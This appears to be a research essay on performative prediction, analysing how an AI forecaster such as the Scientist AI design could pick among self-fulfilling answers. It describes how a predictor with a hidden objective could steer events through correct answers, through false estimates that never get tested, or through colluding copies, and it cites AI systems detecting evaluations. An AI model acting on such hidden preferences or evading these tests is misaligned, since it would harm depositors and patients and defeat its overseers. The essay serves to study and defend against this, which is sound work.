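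The permitted reshufflings include relabelling fixed points of equal prior probability. The bank's curve is symmetric, so it stays the same if we exchange "run" with "no run" and every released q with 1 − q. If the prior is also symmetric and the two outcomes differ in no other way, an invariant training process can't systematically favour 0.941 over 0.059.

However, real runs differ from calm in many other ways, such as lawsuits and lost jobs, and the reshuffling would need an equally probable counterpart for each. Even the bad news that added 0.05 to the probability of a run breaks the symmetry, because the correct forecasts become 0.167, 0.333 and 1. Exchanging q with 1 − q then no longer turns correct forecasts into correct forecasts, so this reshuffling can't rule out a bias towards 1.

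### The random walk and its limits

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a walk along the integers. At each step, the walker moves one place right or left. The probability of a move to the right equals the released forecast of that move, except that it can't fall below 1/4 or rise above 3/4, so every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is correct.

A predictor could use this freedom to steer the walker. Suppose it has a hidden preference for position 5. It forecasts a move to the right with probability 0.75 when the walker is to the left of 5, 0.25 when the walker is to the right, and 0.5 at 5 itself. Each of these forecasts is correct, and in the long run the walker spends about 78% of the time within one step of 5. Forecasts of 0.5 at every position would also be correct, but the walker would then typically be about 100 steps from the start after 10,000 moves.

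One permitted reshuffling is a mirror image. It flips the random bits that decide each move and replaces each forecast q with 1 − q, so that right becomes left. Let b(z) be the forecast at position z minus one half. An invariant predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z).

To steer towards 5, the predictor has to push right at both 3 and −3, so b is 0.25 at both positions. Under invariance, b would have to be −0.25 at −3, so the predictor can't steer this way.

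The formula for the walk appears to contain a misprint. As printed, the walker moves right when a uniform random number is greater than or equal to the forecast. With a forecast of 0.7, the walker would then move right with probability 0.3, and only a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. Since Bengio and colleagues state that every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is a fixed point, they presumably meant "less than or equal to". The mirror symmetry holds with either inequality, but the predictor has many correct answers to choose from only with the corrected one.

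They acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't prevent all steering. A predictor can satisfy it and still pull the walker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. It can also pull the walker towards 5 from any positive position and towards −5 from any negative one. A predictor that preferred the walker to end up five steps from the start, in either direction, would therefore satisfy the symmetry.

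The protection also depends on how many reshufflings turn the preferred event into a distinct event the system can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. In a second version of the example, the positions form a circle and a random draw after deployment sets the starting point. The positions are then interchangeable, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards a particular one, but few events in the world are this interchangeable.

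The mirror argument is also limited by its assumption that the prior assigns equal probability to all released forecasts. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the system releasing the forecasts that steer towards 5, the posterior would reproduce them and still count as invariant under the definition. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior in this way.

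### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Training might produce a harmful preference by chance even if it never rewards one, so Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability that this happens. Designers first specify a harmful event. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

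They then group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. At any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof consists of averaging over the bands, in each of which the dangerous fraction starts at R or less and grows by a factor of at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound, RC, would be one in a million. These figures are illustrative, because neither quantity can be computed directly. A search could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but it couldn't establish the claim by finding none.

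Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the 1% is illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors with a common cause could occur together much more often.

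This reasoning doesn't apply to choices among correct answers. A system that reports 0.941 for each of a hundred banks makes no errors. If it chose independently and at random between the two stable answers for each bank, the probability of picking the high one every time would be about 8 × 10⁻³¹. But the rule "report the highest correct answer" produces the same hundred forecasts and is no more complicated than a rule that reports the lowest.

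An appendix to the paper describes a similar weakness, which is that the rarity estimate can fail if the harmful deviations lie along directions that contain many predictors and barely change the loss. If the predictor itself released the forecasts and received a Brier score for them, replacing 0.059 with 0.941 would not change its loss.

The Scientist AI design avoids this problem by leaving the choice of answer to the scaffold. This separation prevents a preference in the predictor from acting through correct answers. The bound does not prevent this, because it concerns predictors whose estimates deviate from the posterior.

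The guardrail gives some protection against a bad choice by the scaffold. Announcing 0.941 instead of staying silent raises the log-odds of a run by about 3.6, so a guardrail that checks for runs would block the announcement if its threshold were lower than that. But the guardrail checks only for the harm its designers specified. Many small increases could also add up to a large one even if each stays below the threshold, so Bengio and colleagues must separately assume that the guarded system is safe over its whole period of use.

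### Other places where a preference could act

Even if a predictor can't choose among fixed points, a hidden objective can still influence the outcome through the predictor's estimates for announcements that are never published. Suppose a scaffold asks for the probability of a run under each possible announcement, then publishes an announcement that equals its estimated probability. The predictor overstates the probability by six percentage points for announcements up to 0.5, and by a shrinking amount between 0.5 and 0.6. This removes the lower two fixed points from the estimated curve, so the scaffold publishes 0.941. That forecast is correct, and the false estimates are never tested because the scaffold never announces a lower number.

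Heitzig lists a related problem as open, since outcomes provide data only about the report that the system makes. The safety bound applies to the false estimates because they deviate from the posterior, whereas a choice between two correct answers does not. But a single mistaken belief about how depositors react to reassuring news could produce all of the false estimates, which makes them more likely than thousands of separate errors.

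False estimates can also keep a good answer from being published. If the predictor exaggerates the danger of announcing 0.059, the guardrail may withhold that answer, leaving the probability of a run at the baseline of 0.30. Again, nobody observes what would have happened if the answer had been announced.

A hidden objective could also influence the answer when a question has no fixed point. In the earlier example of a supervisor who guarantees deposits once the forecast reaches 0.5, the probability of a run is 0.9 below that point and 0.1 from there on. A forecast of 0.5 is therefore off by 0.4, and a forecast of 0.499 is off by 0.401. Choosing 0.499 adds only 0.0008 to the expected Brier loss but makes a run nine times as likely. Bengio and colleagues suggest that when no fixed point exists, the scaffold can release an answer that approximately minimises the error. Here, the approximation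 would have to be very precise to exclude 0.499.

A preference could also be part of a coherent but biased model of the world. A predictor that is certain the scaffold will release 0.941 gives 0.941 as its overall probability of a run, and if the scaffold publishes that answer unchanged, the expectation comes true. Bengio and colleagues exclude priors and datasets that somebody has engineered to steer events, so their argument doesn't address a bias introduced through them.

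Such a bias can matter even on questions where the forecast doesn't change the answer. Shifting a report from 0.30 to 0.40 worsens the expected score by 0.01, but only if somebody eventually learns the answer and scores the report. People may never learn whether a bank's managers meant to deceive their auditors, but a regulator may close the bank after reading that they probably did.

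## Testing the choice itself

To find out how a system picks among correct answers, a tester needs questions with several known correct answers.

### Comparing the curve with the answer

The tester can privately ask the predictor for the probability of a run on the bank under a series of hypothetical announcements. For announcements of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, an accurate predictor's replies begin 0.05, 0.075 and 0.144. The reply is above the announcement at 0 and below it at 0.1, so if the curve has no jumps, a fixed point lies between them. The reply equals the announcement at 0.5 and crosses it again between 0.9 and 1. The tester can locate the lower and upper fixed points, 0.059 and 0.941, by asking a few more questions in each gap.

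A coarse grid can miss fixed points that lie close together. In Heitzig's startup example, announcements of 0.75 and 1 both produce probabilities below the announced figure, so a tester who moved in steps of 0.25 would miss the fixed points at 0.8 and 0.9. Between those two points, the curve is never more than half a percentage point above the diagonal, so both would vanish if the predictor understated the whole curve by one percentage point. If it overstated the curve by the same amount, the lower one would move from 0.8 to about 0.754, while the bank's lowest fixed point would move only from 0.059 to 0.074.

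Next, the tester asks the ordinary question, on the understanding that the public will see the reply, and compares the reply with the curve:

| Unaided answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | The system reports the baseline and ignores its own influence |
| 0.059 or 0.941 | The system reports a stable fixed point |
| 0.5 | The system solves f(q) = q directly, or answers 50% to everything |
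| 0.986 | The system exaggerates to make the outcome more predictable |

In the Scientist AI design, the predictor produces the curve and the scaffold produces the released number, so this comparison checks whether the scaffold follows its written criteria. When a language model answers the public directly, one network produces both, so the comparison shows which fixed point the network picked but not why. An answer of 0.059 could come from a rule that favours low numbers, a preference for calm, or a starting value that happened to be below one half.

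### Pairs of questions that differ in who benefits

Suppose testers suspect that a system favours the business partners of the company that built it. They write a question about a bank and make two versions, identical except that the bank is the company's partner in one and its rival in the other. They also ask each version both ways round, for the probability of a run and of no run. If depositors react as in the earlier examples, three selection rules give these answers:

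| Selection rule | Partner: run | Partner: no run | Rival: run | Rival: no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest number | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Favour calm | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| Favour the partner | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.059 |

Only the last rule's answers depend on whose bank it is. The first rule would fail a coherence test, and the other two would pass.

The two versions of the question must have the same reaction function and the same baseline, or a harmless rule may look like favouritism. For example, if the partner's baseline is 0.45 and the rival's is 0.55, repeatedly correcting the forecast from the baseline leads to 0.059 for the partner and 0.941 for the rival. Testers can trace both reaction curves first, or state the depositors' reactions in the question.

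Bengio and colleagues recommend minimal pairs for another purpose, to check that a predictor distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether somebody made it. They require training to satisfy a symmetry, but they consider this hard to certify from a system's behaviour, because showing a violation means producing a reshuffling that moves the relevant events. Swapping the partner and the rival is an attempt at such a reshuffling, though in the real world the two banks will never be exact mirror images.

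### How many answers are enough

Take twenty separate questions, each with two stable answers, one of which would serve the suspected objective. If the system were equally likely to give either answer each time, the probability of 16 or more on the suspected side would be

(4845 + 1140 + 190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰ = 0.006.

The numerator counts the ways of getting 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 answers on that side. The testers must name the side beforehand. If a lopsided result in either direction would have counted, the figure doubles to 0.012. The answers must also be independent. Asking a system the same question twenty times provides only one observation if the system always gives the same reply.

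A test of this size detects strong preferences but often misses moderate ones. A system that takes the suspected side 90% of the time will take it on at least 16 of 20 questions in 96% of tests. That falls to 63% of tests for a system that takes it 80% of the time, and to 24% for one that takes it 70% of the time. A system that acted on its objective only when the stakes were high would almost certainly go undetected unless the questions included high-stakes cases.

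A more serious problem is that the test assumes an even split. Testers have little reason to expect a harmless system to choose evenly, because harmless rules are systematic too. Suppose they suspect a preference for calm and ask about runs at twenty banks. The "lowest number" rule gives the calm answer all twenty times, even though it takes no account of outcomes. Under an even split, the chance of that result is about one in a million. Rejecting the even split therefore shows only that something systematic determines the choice, which testers should have expected anyway.

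A better comparison uses pairs of questions that differ only in whether the bank is a partner or a rival. Suppose this difference doesn't affect the system, so it gives the calm answer to each version with probability p. If the two answers are independent, "calm for the partner, run for the rival" has probability p(1 − p), and so does the reverse. Pairs with differing answers therefore split evenly on average, whatever the value of p and even if p varies between questions. If 20 of 40 pairs have differing answers, and 16 of those favour the partner, the figure of 0.006 applies without assuming that the system chooses evenly. The "lowest number" rule produces no differing pairs.

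A result like this may mean that the system favours outcomes that benefit the company, or that it has learned to associate the partner's name with good news. Testers can distinguish these explanations by changing who gains, for instance by adding that the company has bet heavily on its partner's failure. The system would then tend to forecast a run if it favours the company's interests, but would still tend to forecast calm if it associates the name with good news.

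Testing many suspected objectives weakens the evidence further. If testers examine fifty objectives, each with its own twenty questions, and the even split is true for all of them, there is a 26% chance that at least one reaches 16 by luck. With a hundred objectives, the chance is 45%. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% across a hundred objectives, testers would have to require 18 of 20. A system that took the suspected side 80% of the time would then reach that threshold in only 21% of tests. A better method is to use the first set of answers to find the most suspicious objective and then test only that one on new questions, where the chance of reaching 16 by luck is again 0.006. Neither method can detect an objective that nobody thought to test.

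### Answers that nobody releases

The comparison with the curve uses the predictor's own estimates of f, and outcomes test those estimates only at the number the scaffold releases. If a predictor hid the lower fixed points by overstating the danger of low announcements, as in the earlier example, the scaffold would release 0.941 and the comparison would not reveal the overstatement.

One possible check is to have a rival system name the answer it would have released. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies the general problem, with a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees only the results of the government's decisions, so if each side proposes what it thinks best, the record can't show whether the opposition's proposals would have turned out better.

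Babichenko then supposes that both sides care only about winning the comparison, and that one has all of the other's information and more. Some scoring rule identifies the better-informed side in the long run if both commit to their choices simultaneously, but no rule does so in general if one side reacts to the other's choice. With two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half the welfare that the best decisions would bring. Picking an option at random also secures half.

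A rival forecaster should therefore commit to its answer before it sees the released one. Even then, the contest may encourage the release of worse forecasts. Babichenko's tests also identify how informed a forecaster is but not its motives, so a well-informed system with a harmful preference could still win.

### Releasing every candidate some of the time

Economists and computer scientists met the same obstacle in *decision markets*, where traders forecast the result of each option and somebody then picks an option based on the forecasts. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets on the options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this rewards traders for lying.

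In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts put the probability of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade believes the solar figure should be 1/3 and agrees with the wind figure. The company pays experts for improving the forecast, as measured by a quadratic score, but only for the option it takes. If the expert honestly corrects the solar figure, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, the expert can expect to earn 2/9, and the claim about wind is never tested.

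Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025), they showed that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can give a single expert the right incentives if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues show that an expert has a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the decision maker takes each option with some positive probability. The decision maker can then divide the score by the probability of taking the chosen option, so that rarely taken options count as much as common ones.

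For a performative question, the options are the candidate answers. Suppose the scaffold considers 0.059, 0.30 and 0.941. It asks the predictor for the probability of a run under each, favours a candidate that equals its own estimate, and releases that one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Suppose also that the predictor falsely puts the probability of a run at 0.159 if the announcement is 0.059. The scaffold then favours 0.941, the only candidate that still looks self-consistent:

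| Candidate | Chance of release | Weight | Predictor's estimate | True probability | Expected Brier loss if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.159 | 0.059 | 0.0656 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.1847 |
| 0.941 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.0556 |

The weight is 1 divided by the chance of release, so the two cancel and the expected weighted loss is the sum of the last column, 0.306. For an honest predictor it would be 0.296. These totals don't depend on which candidate the scaffold favours, so the predictor can't improve its score by influencing the choice. The false estimate adds 0.01 to the expected loss, the square of the error. Without the weights it would add 0.0005, and if the scaffold always released its favourite it would add nothing.

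This incentive requires some releases that the forecaster knows to be bad. Suppose an honest predictor and a scaffold that favours 0.059 use the procedure on a thousand banks. About fifty banks receive the false forecast of 0.30. Another fifty receive 0.941, which is correct and leads to runs on about forty-seven of them. In total there are about 112 runs instead of 59. Making bad releases rarer would reduce the additional runs but also slow the collection of evidence. Each release of 0.941 in place of 0.059 would still cause 0.88 additional runs on average.

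Evidence that an estimate is wrong can also come too late to prevent many runs. An auditor would need about 22 releases of 0.059 to show that the estimate of 0.159 was wrong by two standard errors. If 5% of forecasts release 0.059, that would take about 440 forecasts. Meanwhile, the scaffold would use the false estimate and release 0.941 to most of the banks, and about 380 of the 440 would suffer runs.

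Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking sufficiently bad options at random, and adds that they may not know the exact probability that they would take each one. Small probabilities also require large amounts of training data. Forecasters need less information than the person who computes the score. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), they don't have to know the decision rule, as long as they can trust that it gives every option some chance. A guardrail breaks that condition if it blocks every announcement that would raise the risk of a run too far. An announcement of 0.941 then has no chance of release, so the estimate for it stays untested.

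Chen and colleagues also assume that experts have no preferences about which option the decision maker takes, and a hidden objective is such a preference. In the bank example, the false estimate raises the overall probability of a run from about 0.11 to 0.86 and worsens the predictor's Brier score by 0.01. A predictor that valued a run at more than about 0.013 points of Brier score would therefore benefit from giving the false estimate. Reweighting makes false estimates score worse, which is enough to discourage a predictor that cares only about its score.

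Consequence invariance rules out using such scores to train or select the Scientist AI's predictor. Outcomes of randomised releases could still be included in a later dataset. They would be unusually informative because they would show what happened after announcements that the scaffold would normally have avoided.

### Ways to avoid the bad releases

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the expert choose the option and receive a reward proportional to the decision maker's resulting utility. Nobody then has to take a bad option on purpose. But Hudson points out that the decision maker has to specify that utility, which is often difficult, and that the outcome may change what the decision maker wants or can report. Paying a forecaster for every bank that survives would favour the release of 0.059, but it would also give the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which the Scientist AI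 design is meant to prevent.

Hudson's own proposal is to make predictors compete. Two or more predictors forecast the result of each option, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. In his example, a hospital decides whether to give extra care to patients whose risk of death is 90% without it and 20% with it. A single predictor does best by claiming that extra care would leave the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, and the predictor's accurate forecast of 90% scores well because the outcome is so predictable. If a second predictor truthfully reports 20%, and the hospital judges each option by its most favourable forecast, the patients receive the care and the first predictor scores lower than the second. Neither predictor gains by steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome, because that raises both scores equally before the subtraction.

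Hudson proved that the best option is chosen in every equilibrium if all the predictors know the true probabilities. Honesty about options not taken is optimal but not strictly so, meaning some false estimates can score equally well. The proof also assumes that each predictor's only objective is its score. Two copies of one network with the same hidden objective could make the same false estimate and each score zero, as they would if both were honest.

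Another approach is to score forecasts against something that can be observed whatever the decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) uses proxies for the consequences of each option, so the experts' scores don't depend on which option is chosen. For the bank, a proxy might be a survey asking depositors how they would respond to various forecasts. Its accuracy would be limited by how well depositors can predict their own panic.

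### Toy worlds

Bad releases do no harm if no real event depends on them. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy opportunities for performative prediction and including the results in the training data, to isolate the effect of a released answer. In the simplest case, a program reads the released number q and then draws the event with probability f(q). Because the designers wrote f, they can check the predictor's estimate for every q, including values that a sensible scaffold would never release.

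The designers should draw the released numbers at random. If the toy records always contained the lowest fixed point, the predictor might learn to predict that the scaffold will give that answer, and such a prediction can be self-fulfilling.

Researchers can also use toy worlds to check how well the tests work. For example, they can train a system to favour one outcome in 80% of cases and see whether paired questions expose this preference as often as calculated. In Hudson's toy experiments, training on the competitive score eliminated manipulative behaviour that the models had learned earlier, and did so faster and more completely than just removing the incentive to manipulate.

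Whether such results apply to real use depends on what the researchers want to know. A predictor that confuses setting an answer with observing one will probably make the same mistake about real banks, so failure in a toy world is informative. Success is weaker evidence, because accurate knowledge of a short program doesn't show that the predictor understands frightened depositors. A numerical habit, such as picking the lowest correct answer, should appear in both settings. A preference about what happens to real banks may not appear in the simulation, because a simulated bank run harms nobody. Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

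Experiments with people and small stakes fall between toy programs and real banks. Naito and Shirado's fourth study was close to a randomised release, because the AI's predictions followed a fixed policy regardless of what the participants were likely to do. The study measured how people reacted to two extreme policies, and it cost a few dollars per person. Testers could trace the rest of the curve for that game by adding groups that receive intermediate forecasts, then compare a predictor's estimates with what people did after each announcement.

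## Asking questions whose answers do not feed back

The question about the bank has three correct answers because it concerns a month in which depositors have read the forecast. A developer can avoid choosing among them by asking a different question, such as what would happen if nobody read the answer, or what would result from each action readers might take.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

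Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, described a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and theirs works as follows:

1. The system gives its answer before a random draw determines whether people will see it.
2. Usually the draw allows release. The developers end the episode with a reward of zero, and only then does anybody read the answer.
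3. Occasionally the draw calls for an "erasure". Nobody reads the answer, and an automated process waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.

Let I be 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. If the system answers q and the outcome is y, the reward is I × S(q, y), where S is the scoring rule. The answer affects the reward only in an erasure, when it can't affect the outcome. The best answer is therefore the probability of the event given an erasure, which is the baseline.

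For the bank, the system answers 0.30. There is only one baseline, so the system has no fixed points to choose from, and steering again requires a wrong answer. A system with a preference for runs could still announce 0.941, but the bank would suffer a run in only 30% of erasures. The wrong answer would add 0.41 to the system's expected Brier loss in each erasure, and two or three erasures would typically be enough to raise suspicion. However, if erasures make up 1% of episodes, the average added loss per question is only 0.004. A system that optimizes only its score has no reason to accept even that, but one with a strong preference for runs might.

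*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world. People read the system's answer in one copy, and the answer is scored against events in the other. Since no causal path leads from the answer to the scored copy, a system that maximises its score gains nothing by using its answer to influence events.

The answer of 0.30 is wrong once people read it, because announcing it changes the probability of a run to 0.244. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error in a small experiment, in which they trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read the prediction. If people did read it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published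 prediction of 6. The network learned only from cases where nobody read its prediction. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not when its predictions were published.

A fully trained network predicts the unread profit, and under the formula the company then earns 1.3 times as much. This leaves a root-mean-square error of about 4.4 across the 26 companies, whose unread profits average 12.5. The self-consistent prediction for the company in the example is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Each company has only one self-consistent prediction, so the experiment shows the error caused by ignoring feedback but doesn't test a choice among several correct answers.

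### What an erasure has to guarantee

The design assumes that the system can't tell an erasure from an ordinary episode when it answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* discusses how policies that fit the training data equally well can behave differently afterwards. One policy predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer, and another predicts what will actually happen. If the system can recognise erasures, both policies answer 0.30 in every scored episode, so training can't separate them. When people do read the answer, the second policy would again have to choose among 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941.

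Training can distinguish the two policies if the draw comes after the answer and nothing reveals it beforehand. With a 1% chance of erasure, a system that predicts what will actually happen has three self-consistent answers: 0.063, 0.506 and 0.932. All three are far from 30%, the frequency of runs in erasures, so scoring penalises them.

The design can also fail because of other forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Suppose two newspapers run identical counterfactual oracles, each with its own 1% chance of erasure, and depositors react to whichever forecast appears. When one newspaper's forecast is erased, depositors almost always read the other's. If both systems give the same answer, and it is 0.063, 0.506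 or 0.932, each is right when its own forecast is erased. There are therefore several self-consistent forecasts again, although neither system ever receives a score for an answer that people read. The newspapers could prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that both forecasts are erased together.

The event must also take place, and be measurable, when nobody reads the answer. Doctors who ask whether a treatment will work learn something useful only if they also test the treatment in erasures. A missing forecast may also alarm people who are used to a daily one. The baseline then describes a day when an expected forecast is missing, rather than a world without forecasters.

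*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning. Nobody has to withhold real answers, but the result depends on how accurately the system models a situation that may never occur.

### A true answer about a different world

Heitzig objects that the reader of a counterfactual answer is not in the world it describes. A depositor who reads "30%" wants to know the risk to her savings now that the figure is public. If she treats the answer as an ordinary forecast, she overestimates that risk by nearly six percentage points.

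One reply is that people often ask about a danger in order to prevent it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks wants its predictions to make themselves false. If only a bank supervisor reads the figure of 0.30 and arranges emergency credit that reduces the risk to 0.05, the forecast has failed in the way the supervisor hoped. A baseline also exists even when no announced forecast could be correct, as in the earlier example of a supervisor who guarantees deposits as soon as the forecast reaches 0.5.

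This reply depends on who reads the answer. If the bank's baseline were 0.60 and the figure became public, the probability of a run would rise to 0.633, because frightened depositors protect themselves by withdrawing money. A counterfactual answer is therefore better suited to a reader who can reduce the risk and keep the figure private than to the public.

Labelling the figure "the risk if nobody had read this" would prevent the depositor from mistaking it for a current forecast. She would still need to know how other depositors respond to the labelled figure, and a separate reaction function describes that response.

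Fornasiere and colleagues draw on this work for the Scientist AI, but they ask the predictor what would happen if it gave each possible answer q, instead of what would happen if it gave none. These questions still account for the answer's effect on the event, and something outside the predictor chooses q. They regard answering such questions accurately as an open problem.

### Conditioning on what carries the influence

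The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes temperature forecasts that influence policy, which in turn affects temperature. It makes a separate forecast for each of several pollution scenarios, so governments can change which scenario occurs without making any of the forecasts wrong.

Boeken and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. Let F be the forecast, Y the outcome, and A a variable that people can observe between the two. The forecaster states a probability of Y for each value of A. Their separation condition is that, once A is known, F carries no further information about Y. In symbols,

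P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

The condition holds if the forecast F affects the outcome Y only through A, and A and Y have no hidden common cause. The right-hand side doesn't contain F, so there is exactly one correct conditional forecast.

Suppose the forecast about the bank affects the probability of a run only by causing or preventing a rush of withdrawals in the first week. If there is a rush, a run follows with probability 0.95, and if there isn't, with probability 0.05. Then

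f(q) = 0.05 + 0.9 × P(rush | do(q)),

and suitable probabilities of a rush reproduce the bank's curve exactly. At the three fixed points, the probability of a rush is 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The correct conditional forecast is "0.95 after a rush, 0.05 otherwise" in all three cases.

A conditional forecast can also be correct when no unconditional forecast can be. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always occur, so every unconditional forecast is wrong. It is correct to forecast that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it, and policymakers who read this forecast will choose distancing.

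Boeken and colleagues proved that if all we know about a system is which variables may influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the separation condition holds. If some influence bypasses A, they can construct a reaction along that path that makes every forecast wrong. A particular system without separation may still have correct forecasts. For example, the original question about the bank has three.

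Separation makes retraining much easier. The unconditional forecast took 18 rounds to get close to 0.941 or 0.059, and its starting value determined which. The two conditional probabilities don't change when the forecast does, so a single round with enough data gives 0.95 and 0.05 from any starting point, as long as both rushes and quiet weeks occur.

Separation can fail in two ways in the bank example. Depositors may keep reading the forecast after the first week, so that it affects the run directly. Or bad loans may cause both the rush and the run. Suppose 20% of banks have bad loans. After a reassuring forecast, a rush occurs at 40% of the banks with bad loans and 1% of the others, so about 91% of the banks with a rush have bad loans. After an alarming forecast, nearly every bank has a rush, so only about 20% of the banks with a rush have bad loans. If bad loans make a rush harder to survive,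 the probability of a run after a rush still depends on the forecast.

A conditional forecast also leaves out the overall risk of a run, which the depositor wants to know. To work that out, she needs the probability of a rush, and publishing an answer to that question would affect the rush. Separation avoids the choice of answer by not asking the forecaster this question. The depositors' behaviour, or whatever else they read, then determines which of the two conditional probabilities applies.

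### Why ordinary scores still fail

Even if separation holds, a forecaster may score better by giving a false conditional forecast. Suppose an event has probability 0.5 if A = 0 and 0.1 if A = 1, and readers bring about A = 1 only if the forecaster states exactly 0.2 for that case. An honest forecaster states 0.1, so A = 0 and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. Stating 0.2 instead brings about A = 1 and reduces the expected loss to 0.10, which includes a penalty of 0.01 for the false forecast.

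The reaction in this example is contrived, but Boeken and colleagues use the same construction to prove an impossibility theorem. The theorem covers any scoring rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, that can give a false forecast of a predictable event a better score than a correct forecast of an unpredictable one. For any such rule, readers could react in a way that satisfies the separation condition and still rewards a false forecast about the value of A that occurs. This holds even if every value of A always has some chance of occurring.

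Boeken and colleagues give two ways round the theorem. The first applies if A is a decision and the reader always takes the option that looks best given the forecasts. The forecaster receives the reader's utility U plus a small accuracy bonus:

score = U + Δ × S′,

where S′ is an ordinary strictly proper score between 0 and 1, and Δ is smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two options. The bonus is then too small to make it worthwhile to mislead the reader into taking a worse option.

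For example, suppose one project succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the reader's utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under the Brier loss alone, the forecaster gains by understating the first project's probability as 0.2, because the reader then picks the second project and the forecaster's expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.19. If Δ is 0.2 and S′ is 1 minus the Brier loss, the forecaster instead scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 by being honest and 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.41 by lying.

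This score has the same drawbacks as Oesterheld and Conitzer's utility-based reward, and the developer must also know the smallest difference between options. It doesn't suit the bank, because no single reader decides whether there is a rush.

The other way round the theorem extends the method that used two identical banks to estimate a forecast's error. Suppose n banks receive the same conditional forecast q and have the same value of A, and a fraction p of them suffer runs. The estimate is

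(p − q)² − p(1 − p)/(n − 1).

If the forecast after a rush is 0.95 and nine of ten such banks suffer runs, the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many groups equals the squared error. The method needs at least two outcomes for each value of A that occurs. It doesn't need separation, but without separation there may be several correct forecasts, all with an expected error of zero.

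Under either method, a forecaster can make some false forecasts about values of A that never occur without penalty. Boeken and colleagues also acknowledge that separation may be hard to justify in practice. In a talk on the same work, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken (2026) notes that even a correct clinical forecast can do harm if it leads to a bad treatment decision. The utility-based score addresses this problem because the forecaster scores highest when the reader takes the best option, whereas the error estimate rewards only accuracy.

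### Two predictors in competition

Hudson also uses forecasts conditioned on the decision maker's action. His hospital example shows why the condition is needed. Extra care cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%. If the hospital asks for one unconditional forecast and gives the care only when that forecast is above 70%, no forecast is correct. Under the Brier loss, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, with an expected loss of 0.13. This forecast is also as harmful as any could be, because patients do not get the extra care.

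In the joint design, competing predictors state the risk for each action. Each predictor's joint score is its own score minus the average of the others', so the joint scores add up to zero. Suppose two predictors both falsely claim that the risk would be 95% with extra care, and both correctly put it at 90% without. The hospital withholds the care, and each predictor's joint score is zero. If one predictor instead reports the true 20% risk with care, and the hospital judges each action by its most favourable forecast, the patients receive the care. The truthful predictor then has an expected Brier loss of 0.16 and the other has 0.7225, so their expected joint scores are +0.5625 and −0.5625. The shared lie is not an equilibrium, because either predictor can gain by telling the truth.

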